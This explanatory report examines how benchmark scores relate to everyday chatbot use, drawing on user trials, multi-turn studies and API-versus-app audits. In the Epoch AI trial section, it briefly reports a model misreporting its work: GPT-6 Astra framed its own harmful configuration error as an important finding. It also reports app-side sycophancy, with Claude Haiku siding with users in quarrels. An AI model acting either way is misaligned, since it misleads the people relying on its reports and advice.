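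The answer depends heavily on whose usage the forecaster chooses. If Miller and Tang's shares are scaled down to total 100%, technical assistance has a 35% weight, and the same 20-point gain contributes 7 points instead of 0.92. The weights differ partly because the definitions differ and partly because Claude prompts matched to job tasks include far more programming than ChatGPT's consumer messages. A forecast about a coding assistant therefore needs different weights from one about a chatbot on people's phones.

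Even with the right weights, the sum gives every message equal value. A reply that persuades someone to have a lump examined counts the same as one that helps someone name a pet. Weighting by value would be better, but nobody has a good measure of how much each message is worth to its sender.

Users may also fail to notice an improvement. Someone who asks five questions a week and gets a good answer 90% of the time gets about one bad answer every two weeks. If the rate rises to 94%, that person avoids about one bad answer every five weeks. The difference is hard to notice and unlikely to change the person's habits. For some tasks, the answers are already good enough that a better model isn't worth its price. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that paying for Claude Fable 5.2 isn't justified for many tasks.

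The sum can also be too low. If people rarely use chatbots for a task because the answers are bad, that task's share of use is close to zero, so it adds almost nothing to the sum, however much the model improves at it.

### Whether off-topic scores still carry information

Whether benchmarks cover everyday uses may matter less than it seems, because scores on different benchmarks rise together. A model that does better at mathematics usually does better at law exams and programming too, so a mathematics score could help predict how good a model's recipes are, even though the test contains none. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this pattern to predict a model's results on many tests from a single number.

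Newer models usually improve on many kinds of tasks at once. In Lee's breakdown of GPT-6 Astra, the scores for mathematics and software engineering were six index points apart. That is about five months of progress at the index's recent pace, so a model released a year later would probably be better at both. Models have also improved at tasks that are very different from exams. In spring 2026 the best models could barely finish Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. Half a year later they won more than nine in ten runs on its basic setting, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Prior knowledge of the game doesn't fully explain this, since GPT-6 Astra also won 35% of runs on the hardest setting of a sequel released this year.

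But things that rise together over years don't necessarily move together from one release to the next. Height predicts reading ability fairly well among children aged five to twelve, because both increase with age, but it predicts very little within one class of nine-year-olds. A forecaster comparing a new model with the one from three months ago is closer to the second case. These tests, including the video game, also all have results that a machine can record, so their agreement with each other doesn't show that they agree with performance on tasks a machine can't mark.

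### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI's trial of models on its staff's work is a good test of this argument, because people graded the results and much of the work was open-ended. The idea dates from February 2026, when a researcher there tried to get AI agents to do his job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes choosing tasks that people regularly do and repeatedly testing how well AI does them.

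Mantell and Stewart report that in the October round, six models each attempted 11 tasks, from graphic design to planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help. Graders then scored each model's work against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

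Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back all of that work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented this as an important finding about the models it was testing. The models were generally better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment, as one would expect if progress were fastest where answers are easy to check.

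The November round included two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, that roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's index. Hong found that Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable. Their index scores alone would not have predicted this gap.

This doesn't refute the argument from correlated scores. Large differences in benchmark scores did carry over to real work. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the leaders on benchmarks, and in October they struggled even on the well-defined tasks. The trial is also small. With 11 equally weighted tasks and one attempt at each, a complete failure on one task can lower a model's average by nine points, so two unlucky attempts could produce a gap of about 17. A reasonable reading is that a big rise in the index makes improvement on an untested task likely, but a rise of a few points is weak evidence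 of improvement on any particular task.

The trial also shows how use can change suddenly while scores rise gradually. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. A model that got each chart mostly right would have scored respectably, but someone would still have had to check and fix every chart.

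Ordinary users need more accuracy for some things than for others. A draft complaint to an airline that is two-thirds right is useful to someone who can spot the errors, but it could be worse than nothing for someone who can't.

### Tests built from real conversations and real work

Benchmark designers have tried to close the coverage gap by starting from real requests. WildBench, an early attempt released in 2024 by researchers led by the Allen Institute for AI, used 1,024 difficult requests from the WildChat collection. A language model graded the replies using a checklist for each request. But the selection favoured hard requests over common ones, and WildChat already overrepresented programming. The people who wrote the requests also did not judge the answers.

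OpenAI's GDPval benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) instead takes its tasks from paid work in 44 occupations, across the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. By 2025 the quality of the best models' work was approaching that of the experts, and scores were rising roughly linearly over time.

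The tests that followed in 2026 disagree about which work to include:

| Benchmark | How its designers chose the work |
| --- | --- |
| GDPval | Occupations in the sectors that contribute most to US GDP |
| JobBench | Duties that workers most want to hand over to AI |
| GDPx | Specialist fields where the most advanced models should matter most |

*JobBench* criticises GDPval for treating economic value as the main reason to automate something. JobBench's designers used a survey of more than 1,500 workers to choose 130 tasks in 35 professions. Reporters, for example, most wanted help with checking facts against source material. Workers' preferences are a sensible starting point for predicting use, because people are more likely to adopt a tool for work they want to be rid of. Kan and colleagues built GDPx from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately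 left out government and real estate. Those choices make GDPx better at testing the limits of what models can do, but less useful for predicting what most people will notice.

An average score on any of these tests can hide how much the results vary. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 Codex, now an old model, the same statistical task 20 times. The task, from a 2016 competition between teams of statisticians, was to write a program to analyse 7,700 datasets. Three of the model's programs didn't run, eight did about as well as the middle-ranking human entries, and two gave estimates wrong by more than 100 billion standard deviations. A benchmark that ran the task once could have recorded any of these results, and a user who asks once could get any of them. An error of 100 billion standard deviations is at least easy to spot, unlike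 a slightly wrong dose of a medicine.

Benchmark tasks modeled on real work are also tidier than the work itself. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* points out that the tasks in two more tests of professional work, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, are well defined and relatively self-contained. High scores would therefore mean that people delegate more of the execution to AI, not that AI could do the whole job.

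The larger omission for everyday use is private life, since even a perfect test of paid work would leave out the two-thirds of consumer ChatGPT messages that are unrelated to work. Work tests also begin with a complete brief from an expert, whereas a parent asking about a child's rash may not know that the new washing powder matters. A benchmark can include that difficulty only if its designers test the model with live users or imitate them well.

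## Testing the model together with the person who uses it

A benchmark question normally contains everything a model needs to answer it, but a real user's first message often leaves out details that seem obvious to the user or that the user doesn't know matter. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, give the example of a school maths problem in which Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes. The benchmark version gives both numbers and asks how long he needs to get to 60. Someone chatting might start with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and mention the melting four messages later.

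Researchers can measure how much the user affects the result by giving the same task to a model alone and to people who can consult the model. They then grade the people's conclusions, regardless of what the model told them. Such studies are slower and more expensive than benchmark runs, so there are few of them. The two most informative ones used models that are now old.

### The same exam questions with and without people

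In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) turned 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU into conversations. The questions covered mathematics at three levels, physics and moral judgment. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and in the main study paid them $5 plus ten cents per correct answer. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot running either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Some people had to try each of those nine alone first, while others could go straight to the chatbot. The main study and two pilot studies produced 7,336 conversations in total.

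For comparison, Chang and colleagues put every question to each model 50 times without a person involved. When the model could reply only with a letter, as in many benchmark runs, its accuracy differed from that of the people using it by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 10 points when it could answer in its own words. The table shows the models' results when answering in their own words, next to the results of people who went straight to the chatbot.

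| Subject | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elementary mathematics | 99% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| High school mathematics | 85% | 70% | 64% | 62% |
| College mathematics | 73% | 52% | 41% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 97% | 84% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 72% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

On its own, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama on average. The gap between people using GPT-4o and people using Llama was only 9 points among those who went straight to the chatbot, and 5 points among those who had tried the question first. Anyone who expected the same 25-point gap between users would have overestimated it by a factor of about three to five.

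Chang and colleagues also checked whether the questions a model got right alone were the ones people got right with its help. The correlation was about 0.45, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This means the model's own accuracy on a question accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's accuracy. Noise explains only part of the mismatch. Only a handful of people answered each question with each model, but if people had been exactly as accurate as the model alone, the correlation would still have been 0.88 to 0.94 with that much noise. Taking into account how well people did on each question without help raised the correlation only to between 0.55 and 0.63.

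People leave things out, which lowers accuracy, but they also catch the model's errors, which raises it.

To study the first cause, the researchers looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone had got right all 50 times. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. Most of these people had not typed out the original question. They often asked a related but ambiguous one, for example by leaving out a fact that a maths problem depended on.

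The second cause appeared on questions that GPT-4o alone got right less than 10% of the time. In about half of the conversations where people answered one of these correctly, GPT-4o had given them the right answer, so their way of asking seems to have helped. In the other half, they picked the right option even though GPT-4o hadn't given it to them. People had more chances to do this with Llama because it made more mistakes. The stronger model also has more accuracy to lose when people leave things out, so both causes narrow the gap between the models. On the moral scenarios, people in the Llama group got 79% right without help, so Llama's own score of 49% hardly mattered.

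Chang and colleagues disabled copying and pasting of the questions, to imitate someone who has a question in mind rather than on a page. This limits how well their results apply to schoolwork, because a student with a worksheet can paste or photograph the whole problem. For that student, the model's score is probably a better guide. Tutoring made up about a tenth of ChatGPT messages in 2025, so this exception could cover a good deal of use.

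### The Oxford medical trial

The best controlled trial is on health, one of the most common uses of chatbots. Bean, Payne and colleagues reported it in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each from five options, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The scenarios also included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to decide what to mention.

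The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. One group used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, another used one based on Llama 3, and a third used one based on Command R+, a model that searches the web before it replies. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

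| Stage at which a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reply of the model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation between person and model | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

GPT-4o lost 29 points between the first stage and the second, and at least another 31 between the second and the third. Command R+ did worst alone but best in conversation, although the margins of error are about six points, so this may be chance.

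The first loss came partly from people leaving information out of their messages. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those, the person added more later. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. One also mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room, though it could have asked how the headache started.

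The second loss happened when people had to choose among the model's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct. People listed 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than the models had. Because the scoring didn't penalise wrong guesses, someone who wrote down everything GPT-4o suggested would have received credit 65.7% of the time. Part of the loss therefore came from people leaving out suggestions when they had no good way to tell which were correct.

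Participants also judged what kind of care the patient needed. GPT-4o alone got this right 64.7% of the time, but only about 43% of the participants' answers were right. No chatbot group differed significantly from the control group on this question. The control group was more likely to name a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

The Oxford control group could search the web, while the people working alone in *ChatBench* weren't allowed to look anything up. This difference may explain why the Oxford result looks inconsistent with *ChatBench*, where GPT-4o raised people's accuracy in high school mathematics from 41% to 70%. The Oxford comparison is more relevant for predicting use, because anyone who can open a chatbot can also open a search engine.

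However, people may keep using a chatbot that doesn't help them. After the trial, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family, including for medical questions. Yet they had done no better than the control group at choosing care, and worse at naming conditions. Poor accuracy results therefore may not mean that people will give up on medical chatbots.

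### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict the result

Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have revealed the problem. They first selected 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that covered the same conditions as their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated.

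An exam question tests whether a model can get from symptoms to a diagnosis, which these models could do. It leaves out the two steps where accuracy fell in the trial, because the examiner has already picked out the symptoms and no patient has to choose between the model's suggestions.

The second test replaced the participants with a language model. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge, read the scenario and consulted each of the three models, for a total of 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. Their answers were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients' choices of care were either all correct or all incorrect. The scenarios that were hard for them also differed from the ones that were hard for people, and for naming conditions,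 there was no relationship between their scores and those of the real participants.

All the simulated patients were copies of one model, which helps to explain why they behaved alike. They probably also passed on the symptoms more completely than people do, since they were given the scenario as text and language models are good at summarising text. Real participants had the scenario on their screens too, but they had to read it, decide what mattered and type it.

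Training a simulator on real conversations makes it more realistic. Chang and colleagues trained one on people's conversations about 60% of their questions and tested it on the remaining 40%. The correlation between its accuracy and real people's accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for Llama. Before this training, the simulator made far too few mistakes. For Llama, though, the accuracy of the model on its own had a correlation of 0.61, so even the trained simulator added little. Training also required a large set of human conversations, and the simulator might not work for a different kind of task or for a model that people talk to differently.

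### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Simulated users are more useful for studying how a model behaves than for predicting what people will do. Laban and Hayashi used them to test how models respond when a request is spread over several messages. They took 600 benchmark instructions from six tasks, including writing code, doing school mathematics and summarising documents, and split each instruction into small pieces. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, average performance fell from 90% when the instruction was given whole to 65% when it was given in pieces.

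When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces didn't cause the drop. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction across just two messages was enough to cause problems.

This can happen with the problem about Jay's snowballs. A model told only that he makes 20 an hour and wants 60 will answer three hours. It is then told that 2 melt every 15 minutes, or 8 an hour, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. Laban and Hayashi found that models often answer before they have enough information, fill the gaps with guesses and then rely too much on their earlier answers. The two reasoning models in the test did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more guesses.

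Giving the instruction in pieces mainly made the models less consistent. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared the best results with the worst. The best results fell by 16% on average, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled. Repeating everything in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77% on four of the tasks, still below the 93% it scored when it had the whole instruction from the start.

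*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's own earlier replies mislead it. The study replaced each of the model's earlier replies in finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last reply again. On tasks with a right or wrong result, this turned about half of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures, though some answers would have changed on a second run anyway. Replacing the replies helped a lot when the model had to call other software but made results worse when it had to write code. The average gain over all tasks was less than three points, so deleting old replies isn't a general solution.

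*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that Laban and Hayashi's simulated users were too passive because they didn't correct the model's wrong guesses. A real person who was told "three hours" might well reply that the snowballs are melting. The paper reports that rewriting the user's messages to clarify their meaning recovered much of the lost performance. But Laban and Hayashi think their simulation was, if anything, too easy, because the user always supplied every necessary fact eventually and never strayed from the subject.

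*ChatBench* has evidence for both views, since some people caught errors and others never supplied the missing fact. The 25-point drop is good evidence that models do badly when instructions arrive gradually, but it isn't an estimate of how large the drop is for real users.

### Before the problem has been put into words

Even these tests begin with a problem that someone has already defined. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) studies the earlier stage, when the patient has only a vague complaint. The paper uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between that complaint and a description a doctor could use.

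In July 2026, three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, received short, misspelled messages about medical problems. One case opened with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". Later messages revealed that the patient took insulin for diabetes and had skipped a dose, which made a life-threatening complication possible. No first reply included a question about long-term illness or regular medicines. All three models identified the danger once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, so the problem was the missing question rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

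The researchers tried four cases on each of three models. In 9 of the 12 combinations, the first reply gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. The exception was a patient who wrote "chest hurt". All three models replied to that message with emergency warnings and questions. The models seem to have reacted to how alarming the message sounded, which is a problem when a patient describes a serious illness in ordinary terms.

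A short instruction to ask questions first reduced the 9 cases to 0. But Hua and colleagues also ran a harder version, in which a simulated patient revealed facts only when asked. Diabetes came up before the script forced its disclosure in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. The instruction made the models ask questions earlier, but not necessarily the right ones. The study used four cases and no human users, so it shows that this failure still happens in 2026 but not how common it is.

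A much larger study at Google supports the idea that asking questions helps. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one version the user led the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers counted a list as accurate if its top five included the diagnosis the person reported receiving from a health professional. Accuracy was about 28% higher on average in the four versions that asked for more information. Whether the model followed standard medical questions or chose its own made no significant difference.

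Some of the first loss in the Oxford trial might therefore be avoidable without a more capable model. *SymptomAI* provides no evidence on the second loss, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list rather than what users concluded from it.

### Whether newer models would do better

*ChatBench* and the Oxford trial are open to the objection that they tested old models. Bean and colleagues collected the trial's data between August and October 2024, about 16 months before publishing the results. Newer models might ask better questions and explain their answers more clearly. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit.

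Newer models are better at noticing missing facts when they are told what to look for. In *PSEBench*, Han, Young and colleagues (2026) gave models incomplete descriptions of hospital incidents and the rules on which incidents a hospital must report. They scored the models' questions from 0 to 100 on how well they targeted the missing facts. GPT-5.5 scored 77, while Llama 3.1 8B, the weaker model in *ChatBench*, scored 25. The improvement may be smaller in everyday use, because a parent who writes about a child's rash doesn't supply such rules.

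Some tests also make new models look worse than they are. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) responds to a finding that ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. The researchers tested five other models on 17 cases and found that the format of the question mattered a great deal. In one asthma emergency, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when it could answer freely, but when it had to choose one of four letters, it chose the right one in only 4 of 25. Over all the cases, accuracy was 64% in the exam format and 70% with messages written the way a patient might write them. However, language models wrote those messages, and no patient had to decide whether to follow the advice.

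Other results show that newer models still have the problem, but are mixed on whether it has shrunk. In Li and colleagues' repeat of Laban and Hayashi's test, GPT-4o lost 19.3 points when instructions arrived in pieces. Two newer models lost less (13.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5), but DeepSeek V3.2, also newer, lost 21.1. Grok had the highest score of the five models when it received the whole instruction at once, but not the smallest loss, so someone who knew only those scores would have picked the wrong model as the most dependable in conversation.

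*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models on series of questions from real patients. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question in each series and 59.0 on the second, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2, so GPT-5's lead shrank from 17 points to 9. The gap between models also narrowed in *ChatBench*, but people catching errors can't be the cause here. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the best answers of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three sometimes understated how urgent a case was.

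None of these studies settles the objection. There seems to be no published trial in which ordinary people used a model released in 2026, a control group used something else, and researchers scored both groups' decisions. Newer models still lose accuracy in conversation, and it isn't clear that they lose less than GPT-4o did. Luna and Grok lost less, DeepSeek V3.2 lost slightly more, and GPT-5 lost twice as much in *ThReadMed-QA*. There is almost no new evidence on whether people have become better at picking out the right answer once a model has given it.

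A forecaster with a modest budget could run such a trial. The Oxford participants received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, although the doctors' and researchers' time would add much more. The main difficulty is getting enough responses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two models at the usual level of significance, when a proportion p of people choose correctly, the number of responses needed for each model is about

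n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

With p at 43%, as in the Oxford trial, detecting a difference of 5 points requires about 1,540 responses per model. With 600 per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more. Its finding that chatbots didn't help people choose the right care therefore doesn't rule out a small benefit.

The trial should compare the new model with both the old one and a search engine, because people who already get good answers from a search engine may have little reason to switch. It should also use the actual app. Bean and colleagues connected their participants to the models through the API, so their results leave out the effects of anything a finished product adds.

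## Allowing for the product around the model

The company that runs a chat app decides which model replies, how long it works on the reply and what it receives along with the user's message. The company can change any of these without training a new model.

### The layers of a chat product

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give examples, with dates, of most of the layers between a model and the person using it. The example for usage limits is from BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* (2025).

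| Layer | Example from ChatGPT | What it can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden instructions | In January 2026, OpenAI used them to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational | Tone, and whether people enjoy the chat |
| Choice of model | Since October 2026, Plus and Pro users get GPT-6 Sol, while Free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna | Accuracy |
| Reasoning time | OpenAI shortened the standard setting twice in early 2026 | Accuracy on hard questions, and the wait |
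| Memory | In January 2026, ChatGPT got better at finding details in a subscriber's old chats | How much people have to explain |
| Search | In March 2026, OpenAI improved the answers GPT-5.3 Instant gives after a web search | How current the facts are |
| Usage limits | In August 2025, free users could send GPT-5 ten messages every five hours before a smaller model took over | Number of messages, and accuracy after the limit |
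| Price | From November 2025, people in India could get a year of the Go plan for nothing | Who gets which plan |
| Screen design | Since October 2026, a reply can include a working calculator or bill splitter | What people think of asking for |

Someone who runs a benchmark through the API usually chooses the model and its reasoning time and leaves out the product's other layers. Launch announcements also tend to feature the strongest model, which most people may not get. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but in ChatGPT's ordinary chat tab only the "Pro" reasoning option uses it. Astra's scores are therefore a poor guide to the reply a free user gets to a question about a leaking tap. Finding out which model that user has can take some work, because OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists the older GPT-5.6 Luna for Free and Go, while the release notes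 list GPT-6 Luna.

Some layers affect how pleasant or convenient a chatbot is more than how accurate it is. When OpenAI adjusted the tone and conversational flow of GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it described such issues in its *Model Release Notes* as "nuanced problems that don't always show up in benchmarks". Memory can also make up for an incomplete message. If the woman who wants to write to her estranged brother told the chatbot about the funeral last month, she may not have to explain it again. She would have to explain it to a rival chatbot, which gives her a reason to stay even if the rival has better benchmark scores.

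### Identical questions through the API and the app

The best measurement of the difference between API and app is the Stanford audit by Wang and colleagues, published in September 2026. From March to May of that year, they sent identical prompts through both the API and the app to two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. Six of the nine benchmarks tested general abilities such as school mathematics and common sense. For these six, the researchers used a condensed set of 858 questions instead of the original 28,659 because apps are slow to test. The other three benchmarks tested social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy, meaning whether a model sides with the user in a quarrel.

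Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did worse in the app, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. The apps were also less consistent. Two answers to the same question were either both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the app, so mismatches were about two-thirds more common in the app.

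For ChatGPT, the gap between API and app was as large as the difference between two models. GPT-5.4 Thinking lost 4.6 points in the app, while its API scores differed from those of GPT-5.3 Instant by an average of 4.5 points. A forecaster who wanted to know how much users would gain from the newer model could average the nine benchmark scores:

| | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Difference |
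| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| API | 86.0% | 89.7% | 3.7 points |
| App | 83.9% | 84.7% | 0.8 points |

Nearly four-fifths of the improvement disappeared in the app. Much of this came from WinoGrande, a test of working out which of two things a sentence refers to, where GPT-5.4 Thinking fell from 94% to 75%. Without WinoGrande, the newer model's lead still shrank by almost half, from 4.3 points through the API to 2.4 in the app.

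The gap between API and app scores varied widely by task. On MMLU, the academic multiple-choice test, average accuracy fell from 94.7% through the API to 93.2% in the app. On the quarrels, the average score fell from 79.1% to 67.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the writer in both versions of a quarrel 27% of the time through the API and 56% of the time in the app, though GPT-5.3 Instant was slightly less sycophantic in the app. The API scores were therefore a worse guide to how the apps handled personal advice, which people ask chatbots for far more often than they ask them exam questions.

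Large differences between models carried over from the API to the app better than small ones. The seven systems scored between about 12% and 63% on the knowledge benchmark, and their order was almost the same in the app as through the API, with a rank correlation of 0.96. On MMLU they all scored between about 92% and 96%, and the correlation was only 0.11. When models are nearly tied on an API leaderboard, their order there is poor evidence of which is better in the app.

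### What could have caused the gap

Wang and colleagues designed the audit to rule out the simpler explanations. They sent each question both ways within seconds, so that an update couldn't affect only one side. They used a new chat and a fresh browser each time, switched off memory and chat history, and spread the five runs over several accounts on the same plan. They disabled web search in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no such setting, so they added an instruction not to search. They removed the app's formatting before scoring.

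They then tried to reproduce the app's behaviour through the API. Versions of the companies' hidden instructions circulate publicly, and adding them made the API about as inconsistent as the app. But the accuracy gap hardly changed. For the five systems with such instructions, its average size, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing how randomly the model picks its words made no significant difference to accuracy. Changing the reasoning time mattered in only one of the combinations they tried, and not enough to explain the overall pattern.

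The audit's main limit is that companies don't disclose which saved version of a model runs behind an app. The researchers matched each app to the closest API model by name and documentation, so the two may not have been the same model. This makes it hard to tell which layer caused the gap. This uncertainty matters less for predicting use, because people get whatever the app runs.

The choice of settings and accounts is a bigger problem for a forecaster. An app with search on might well beat the API on questions about recent events, so the 3.4 points don't measure the effect of the whole product. The ChatGPT accounts were on the Enterprise plan and the others were on paid personal plans, so the results may not hold for free users.

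### Questions put to people's own accounts

Two of the audit's researchers had already studied the apps with personal settings left on. For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Angelina Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. (Jennifer Wang led the audit.) The participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the replies into a survey. The researchers also sent the prompts many times to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API.

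Nine prompts asked for five recommendations each, for things like films, restaurants and haircuts. For all nine, the replies varied more between people's accounts than between API runs. When the prompt asked for companies, Tesla was among the five in 93% of API replies but only 35% of account replies. The audit found that apps are somewhat less consistent than the API even with memory off, but only by about two points, so most of the gap between accounts and API runs probably comes from the accounts themselves.

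Some variety is appropriate, since two people who ask for a restaurant should get different answers if one is vegetarian and the other lives 2,000 miles away. Variety is harder to defend on questions with one right answer. Two of the prompts were medical questions from MMLU, and on one of them people's accounts produced all four possible answers. However, the researchers wanted to avoid obvious questions, so they had picked benchmark questions that the models already answered inconsistently through the API. The study used four such questions in total, which is too few to show how much personalisation lowers accuracy on a whole benchmark.

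Wang, Ho and Koyejo simulated ten users on 514 MMLU questions by placing either an unrelated past conversation or a short description of the user before each question. The same model's score varied between simulated users by roughly 3.7 points, the gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. For Gemini, every simulated user got a lower score than any ordinary run. Both models tested are now old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant history. Still, people using the same app can get answers of different quality, so a published score is best read as a typical value.

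### Two chatbots built on GPT-4o

The product also affects how people judge a model. Many German universities offer their own chatbot, usually a commercial model behind the university's web page. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 526 students and staff at one such university in spring 2025. Of these, 116 regularly used both the university's chatbot and ChatGPT. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o, though users of the university's version could switch to other models.

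The university's page had its logo and colours and showed how much of the monthly allowance was left. Chats on it weren't used to train models. Unlike ChatGPT, it showed no warning during the chat about possible mistakes.

| Average rating from 1 to 5 | University chatbot | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 |
| Made-up facts noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 |
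| Usefulness | 4.01 | 3.98 |

Users' lower concern about privacy was reasonable, given the rules on training, but their impression that the university's chatbot made up fewer facts was probably wrong. Hannig and colleagues gave both products 50 questions that tend to attract false answers, and the university's chatbot got 25 wrong while ChatGPT got 19 wrong. The difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the users' impression. On a second test, of recognising false answers in 10,000 examples, the university's chatbot was ahead by less than two points. The results were the same for the 68 people who had never switched to another model.

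People trusted the university's chatbot more but used it less. Nearly half used ChatGPT at least several times a week, while the most common answer for the university's chatbot was several times a month. They used the university's version mainly for work and study, and ChatGPT for private purposes too. This difference may explain some of the ratings, since people who use a chatbot more often and for more subjects have more chances to notice a mistake. The researchers didn't assign people to products at random, so nobody can tell whether the logo, the missing warning or something else raised trust. But a forecaster relying on GPT-4o's scores would have wrongly predicted the same ratings and use for both products.

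### GPT-5's automatic choice of model

Before August 2025, ChatGPT subscribers had to choose from a menu of models such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, and few people knew which was best for which task. GPT-5 replaced most of this menu with what OpenAI called "a single auto-switching system". Fortune (2025) reported that a router switched to deeper reasoning when a question needed it. This was meant to give people slow, careful answers to hard questions and fast answers to easy ones without their having to judge which was which.

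GPT-5's router broke down on the day of the launch, though the models behind it and their benchmark scores hadn't changed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the switching had been down for a chunk of the day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber".

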